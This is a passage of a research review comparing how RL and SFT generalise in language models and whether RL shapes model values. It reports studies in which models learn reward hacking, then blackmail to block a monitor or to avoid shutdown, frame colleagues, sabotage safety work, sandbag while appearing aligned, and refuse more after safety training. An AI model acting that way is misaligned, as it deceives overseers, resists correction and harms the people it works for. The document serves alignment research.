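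Their explanation is that a model that judges answers is often simpler than one that produces them. The game of 24 has 1,820 possible combinations of card values. Checking an equation takes the same few steps for all of them, while finding one takes a search. Training on a limited set of comparisons can therefore find a good judge more easily than a good player. RL then has to search only among players that score well under some simple judge, which rules out many that fit the comparisons by coincidence.

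Swamy and colleagues tested this by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to write summaries. They used the same optimiser for both routes so that a difference in optimisers could not explain the results. They report evidence against several rival explanations, including the idea that RL does better only because it keeps the model closer to its starting point, but they say these factors may still contribute.

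The account fits RLHF better than the card game. In RLVR a developer writes the checker, so it doesn't have to be learned, and its verdicts give the model information that it wouldn't get from training on demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues say that similar arguments apply to a slightly different case, in which a reward model is trained on a checker's verdicts. A simple judge can also be wrong. If people happened to prefer longer summaries in most comparisons, "longer is better" would be a very simple rule for the judge to learn, and RL would generalise that rule instead.

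### Better data for SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues' results and *Retaining by Doing* both suggest that the text a model trains on matters more than whether the method is RL or SFT. Hou and colleagues tested this for transfer between subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with either RL or SFT, then tested it on twelve benchmarks outside maths, covering science, planning, common sense and exams in Chinese.

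SFT at first used one correct solution per problem. Some solutions came from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, and others from the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. Because RL had used eight rollouts per problem, SFT then used the same total of about 138,000 responses. Nearly 99,000 of these ended in a wrong answer, matching the failure rate during RL.

The table gives average scores. Those in the middle column are calculated from the individual scores that Hou and colleagues report, leaving out MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, two related tests of knowledge and reasoning.

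| Training | Twelve tests, one solution per problem | Ten tests, one solution per problem | Twelve tests, as many responses as RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 38.7 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 44.4 |
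| SFT, 70% RL-trained model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 | 42.9 |

(RL used its usual eight rollouts per problem throughout. Hou and colleagues label the larger mixtures inconsistently, so the figure of 42.9 assumes that they list them from the least Qwen3-14B data to the most.)

RL looks far better than SFT when SFT trains on one solution per problem, but the best SFT model is slightly ahead when it trains on as many responses as RL. Hou and colleagues say that SFT generalises better than RL in that case. However, the lead of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error, and they did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is safer to call the two equal. The results were similar with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

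Much of the original gap came from the two MMLU-Pro tests. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, probably because most of its responses contained no answer the scoring program could read. Without those two tests, the 70/30 mixture comes within 0.2 points of RL even with one solution per problem. RL also transferred unevenly. It changed five of the twelve scores by a point or less but raised the planning score from 23.3 to 50.1.

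This doesn't make RL unnecessary, because the best SFT data came mostly from a model trained with RL, so SFT was mostly copying useful responses that RL had found. SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions alone reached only 36.7, even with the larger dataset. Li and Liu recommend a comparison with SFT on the base model's own correct answers, which would show how much RL had contributed to the RL-trained model's responses.

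Unlike ordinary SFT, GRPO also concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, because it gets no signal from those that the model always solves or always fails. Hou and colleagues report that *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that accept images, attributes part of RL's advantage to this filtering and proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. Hou and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since SFT did better outside maths when they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL than when they used the larger set.

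### The same training in two models

RL on the same data can improve one model's performance on other subjects and worsen another's. Cheng and colleagues, whose maths runs both widened and narrowed coverage, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with RL on 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Success in maths therefore did not reliably predict whether a model would improve at other tasks or forget how to do them.

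They also ran SFT on 40,000 maths solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model got worse on every subject outside maths. The Qwen model got worse on many of them but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the RL-trained models on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

Cheng and colleagues explain this with their model of a solver that picks a strategy from a list. RL reinforces every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only those in the demonstrations. Suppose algebra and working backwards both solve the training problems, but the teacher always uses algebra. After RL, the solver still works backwards now and then. After enough SFT, it never does, and it fails any new problem that requires working backwards. A teacher whose habits resemble the solver's would do less harm, which fits the milder losses in Qwen.

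Two features of the design make the contrasts harder to interpret. The Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned, so Qwen had more to gain from learning to answer in a suitable form and Gemma had more to lose. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, which could explain some of the extra forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison is more convincing on forgetting because they tried many settings for both methods.

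The evidence doesn't support the claim that RL generally transfers to other subjects better than SFT. In Hou and colleagues' tests, RL did better than SFT trained on one solution per problem, but the advantage disappeared when SFT used responses similar to RL's and equal in number. Whether any transfer occurs depends on the model and the benchmark.

### Does it take many examples?

The claim is that RL can generalise principles from many examples, but most of these experiments don't test whether the number of examples matters. Chu and colleagues increased the amount of computation, but every card hand in training used the same rule for kings. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings and the method. Neither comparison can show whether RL generalises better when it has more examples or more varied ones.

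A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on a single value for the face cards and another on several, then try both on a value that neither had seen. SFT on several values might do much better. If a king is sometimes 10 and sometimes 13, a model that ignores the stated rule will often be wrong during training, so SFT would push it to use the rule. Yu and colleagues describe work that varies the wording of SFT prompts for a similar reason.

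Hou and colleagues varied the number of examples, but only for SFT. They compared datasets with one, two, four and eight responses per problem, and used a language model to label the solution methods in each. The labels included 138 methods, most of them rare, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. When they repeated a smaller dataset to match the computation used on a larger one, results outside maths were worse than with the larger dataset, so the variety of responses mattered and not just the amount of training.

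They then removed responses that used rare methods. A model trained on the remaining data used those methods in 40 correct responses on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained on the full data. This is reasonable evidence that a model can learn a rare method from maths data through SFT and use it in other subjects, if the data contain enough examples of it.

Hou and colleagues also prove, for a very simple network, that SFT fails on methods that are too rare in its data, while RL learns all the correct methods equally well. The RL result depends on the assumption that every correct method starts with the same probability. When the starting probabilities differ, as they do in real models, RL tends to favor the more common method.

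Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's RL training on maths. The model got better at programming, but the improvement did not spread to every other subject.

Shao and colleagues found that RL on a single maths problem improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as RL on the full training set, which casts some doubt on the claim that RL learns general rules from its examples. To show that it does, a researcher would need a task on which training on one example brings little improvement but training on a thousand varied examples brings a lot.

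## Does a short run of RL change a model's values or only its manner?

The experiments on transfer mostly scored answers as right or wrong, but developers also use RL to change a model's behavior, for instance to make it admit mistakes. Suppose a coding assistant has to make a program pass a set of tests. It can fix the program or add a line that ends the program before the tests run, which a poorly written checker counts as a pass. The second option is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the developer did not intend.

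Suppose the developer uses RL to discourage this. A model that still adds the line but apologises for it has changed only its manner, while one that stops adding it to the kinds of program it practised on has changed a habit. We would have better reason to speak of a principle, or loosely of values, if the model also behaved honestly in unfamiliar tasks, when cheating earned a higher reward, and after further training on something else.

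### Many characters in one model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply something like the reweighting idea to a model's behaviour. To predict text, a model has to imitate many kinds of speaker, including real people, fictional villains and robots. They propose that a model learns these characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. In a strict version of this view, each training example is evidence about who is speaking, so training on a response favours the characters most likely to have given it.

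The KL-penalised optimum can give the same result when β is very small, because it keeps the rewarded outputs in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model in effect picks a character $c$ with probability $\pi_0(c)$, and that character earns the reward with probability $p_c$. After RL on one problem, the character's new probability is

$$\pi^*(c)=\frac{\pi_0(c)\,p_c}{\sum_{c'}\pi_0(c')\,p_{c'}}$$

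Suppose a model faces problems it can pass only by using an exploit, and it plays a conscientious character 99% of the time and an unscrupulous one 1% of the time. Suppose also that its choice of character carries over from each problem to the next.

| Does the prompt allow the exploit? | Conscientious character uses it | Unscrupulous character uses it | Unscrupulous share after 1 problem | After 2 | After 24 |
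|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1% | 50% | 34% | 96% | practically 100% |
| Yes | 40% | 50% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 68% |

Without permission to cheat, two problems are enough to make the unscrupulous character dominant. With permission, the same code is much weaker evidence of who wrote it, so the model's character hardly changes at first. But if the unscrupulous character is still even slightly more willing to cheat, enough training will make it dominant.

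Real models show effects of this kind. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model to slip security flaws into simple programs led it to say it wanted to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Other researchers found a feature inside GPT-4o that was more active in misaligned versions of this kind and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed the model's behavior. Most of these experiments used supervised training, so they support the account of characters more directly than a claim about RL.

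Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong, because one of their experiments showed that later training had affected more than the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose between a harmless probability question and a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's text, not answer as the Assistant. It completed the toss with the harmless result 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. The pretrained version typically gave each side about 50%.

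Different kinds of good conduct are also less closely correlated than we would expect if they all came from a single character. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared scores on many alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.11. One common factor explained only 28% of the variation, though this is more than the 15–21% expected by chance.

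### Does heavy RL distort the character?

On LessWrong, a commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* argued that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the models fine-tuned on it had stayed harmless, supporters could have said that training had selected a careless character. The prediction depends on how common each character is and how often it writes such code, and nobody has measured either. Someone replied that models trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century, and that the opposite result would have been much harder to explain with the theory. The critic accepted that this case was harder to dismiss, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

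Another commenter compared the theory with *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. In that scenario, heavy RL distorts the model's existing character instead of switching the model to another one. The model's standard of honesty loosens to permit convenient exaggeration, and gathering resources changes from a means of finishing tasks to a goal in itself. The formula above can't represent this because it fixes what each character does and lets RL change only how often each character appears.

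A related argument is that RL weakens the habits a model learned by imitation. A model trained to predict human text will mostly behave like some human, good or bad, but RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, whether or not any person would do it. People who make this argument expect a model to behave more ruthlessly as more of its ability comes from RL, and they cite recent models that look for loopholes in their tests.

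If light RL selects a character and heavy RL pushes the model away from any human character, the second effect should replace the first somewhere in between. Some writers expect this change to appear first in the model's written reasoning, which RL can make harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is a mild example. But hard-to-read reasoning isn't good evidence that a model's values have changed, because a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage readable writing even if the values stay the same.

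The dilution argument and the idea of a transition are conjectures, and neither specifies how much RL would be enough. Marks and colleagues also expect that much larger RL runs could teach a model to pursue goals that belong to no character. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory predicted models' behavior no worse during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

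### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking is a good test of these ideas because RL itself can teach it. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues added documents about possible exploits to a model's pretraining data, then trained the model with RL on programming tasks where the exploits worked. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

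Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems to require wrong answers, so cheating became the reliable way to pass. The prompt included hints about the exploits. Each run used GRPO for 24 steps, with four problems per step. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

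The researchers then looked for misconduct that the training had never rewarded. In one test, the model could blackmail somebody to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could frame a colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. They combined the results with eight scores from conversations in which another model probed for deception and other harmful behaviour. Misconduct rose along with cheating, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

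In other runs, the training prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that hadn't. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was also the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's experiments, according to Jose and Stastny.

The results support both halves of the claim about RL. A few dozen steps on programming problems changed how the model treated colleagues and users, which is very broad generalisation. But one sentence largely prevented the change, even though the model learned the same exploits. The effect of the reward must therefore have depended on what the model already associated with cheating, presumably from pretraining. This looks like reweighting of kinds of conduct instead of solutions to problems.

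The run had few steps, but it may still have changed the model a lot because its learning rate of 0.0001 is high for RL. Jose and Stastny also note that learning nearly stopped once every rollout cheated successfully. More steps on the same problems would therefore have added little, and the experiment can't show what a long run on varied tasks would do.

Inoculation prompting may not protect models reliably. Jose and Stastny cite a replication at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in the models tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misconduct so that it appears only in certain contexts. A model might behave well in ordinary tests but badly when a prompt resembles those used in training.

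### Good opinions and bad conduct

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether a developer could give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in software. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably. They then ran the same RL without the permissive sentence in the prompt.

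The documents increased misconduct. On a combined misconduct scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The model with documents had already done worse on the blackmail test before RL, but the two groups still differed clearly when that test was left out of the scale.

This is hard to explain with the account of characters. Marks and colleagues cite a model that was trained on many statements saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and that then answered in German when playing Pangolin. If written descriptions can shape a character like this, documents approving of reward hacking should have weakened the link between reward hacking and misconduct.

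Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. Reward-hacking RL alone barely affected how often the model reasoned this way, but training on the documents followed by the same RL made it do so much more often. They acknowledge that the distinction between new and old associations simplifies several differences between the two cases, and they tested only one model and one set of tasks. Still, the experiment shows that a model's stated approval of an action is poor evidence of how later RL will generalise.

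### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to make good behavior spread in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with realistic conversations that called for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. They trained a control model on ordinary data only, using the same amount of compute.

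| Conversations in the 5% | Tests | Better than control | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve subjects | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |

The second row is the better test of new situations because training on health conversations improved conduct in other areas. The score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large improvement but still far from dependable honesty. Those tasks also involve conflicting incentives, since the model can pass only by cheating.

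As a further control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the fifteen traits improved on seven. This suggests that the gains came mainly from what the reward favoured rather than from the topics of the conversations.

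Part of the change was greater caution. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain most of the gain.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The error bars account for the choice of test samples but not for variation between training runs. The trained model also gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark, which is surprising for training aimed at conduct and suggests that the two runs may have differed in other ways.

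RL could have produced this success without creating new values. On new conversations about the trained traits, the control model scored 0.41 and the trained model 0.61. The control model evidently produced some good responses already, and RL may have made them more common. Researchers could check this by measuring the control model's pass@k on these prompts, using the written criteria to judge which responses pass.

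### When a model recognises a test

A model might also learn to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this with 16 tests built from real user traffic. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The other 37 tests must therefore have improved by about 11.5 points on average. The model could have recognised the artificial tests, which would explain part of that difference, but it could also have had little room to improve on ordinary requests.

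The problem is more serious for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which models deliberately underperformed while appearing aligned. If training makes such behaviour rarer in tests, a developer can't tell from the lower score whether the model has stopped scheming or has become better at noticing the tests.

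One proposed remedy is to train a model to apply written principles. OpenAI's deliberative alignment does this by using supervised examples and RL to teach the model to reason through a safety specification before it answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that this improved the model's behaviour in unfamiliar safety scenarios, but we can't tell from this result how much RL contributed, because the method also used supervised training.

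*Self-CTRL* (2026) observes that models often break the principles they state, and it uses RL to make their behaviour and stated principles agree. The training can change either the behaviour or the stated principle. Both produce consistency, but only changing the behaviour makes the model do what the original principle requires, so a developer needs to measure the behaviour itself as well as its agreement with the stated principle.

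### Reasons or examples?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations generalise better than demonstrations. In earlier research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that training on very similar dilemmas greatly reduced blackmail but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. We would expect this if the model had learned a narrow habit.

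Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs improved alignment, even though these texts were nothing like the tests. Anthropic says that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and that its best interventions taught the model to explain the reasons for acting well.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand summary, reports that training on responses that included ethical deliberation lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while the same responses without the deliberation lowered it only to 15%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test. If these figures are right, the content of the training mattered far more than its quantity.

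This mainly compares two kinds of training text, so it doesn't show that explanations work better than rewards. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad gains by rewarding responses, though their written criteria also gave the grader detailed guidance about good conduct. A fair comparison would train one model on explanations and another with rewards, using the same dilemmas and principles for both, and then test them in unfamiliar situations.

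The failure of Jose and Stastny's documents also limits what we can conclude from Anthropic's success. Anthropic's documents encouraged conduct that probably fits the model's existing idea of a good assistant. Jose and Stastny tried to make the model separate cheating from dishonesty, though it already linked the two. An explanation may work best when it agrees with what the model learned in pretraining.

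### Pressure and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the new behavior would survive attempts to undo it. They first started prompts about health and mental health with instructions to play a particular role.

| Instruction | Control model | Model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give poor medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
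| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trained model resisted the harmful instructions much better than the control but responded to the helpful one about as much. So training had not simply made the model less responsive to instructions, and it had changed more than a tone of voice that another prompt could replace.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned both the trained model and a model that had not yet had this RL to give bad medical advice. Their scores on one health benchmark fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. The damage spread less beyond health in the trained model, whose score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

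This looks like a persistent principle, but the comparison has a serious flaw. The second model did not receive the ordinary RL that the control did, so a large amount of RL of any kind might have produced the same resistance. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models tend to return to tendencies learned in pretraining when developers train them further. If so, good conduct added by a short run of RL could fade during later training. But conduct instilled early doesn't always last either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies whether documents about good and bad AI behaviour shape later conduct. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the effect often did not survive further post-training or carry over to more realistic tests. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues say that some of the benefits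 in *Teaching Claude Why* persisted through later RL.

A more demanding experiment would combine these designs. One model would get RL on beneficial traits, another would get the same amount of ordinary RL, and both would then train on programming tasks that reward cheating. If the first model still learned to cheat but did not start blackmailing people, the earlier RL would have limited how far the misconduct spread. If it refused to cheat even when cheating was the only way to earn the reward, that would be much better evidence that it had learned a principle.
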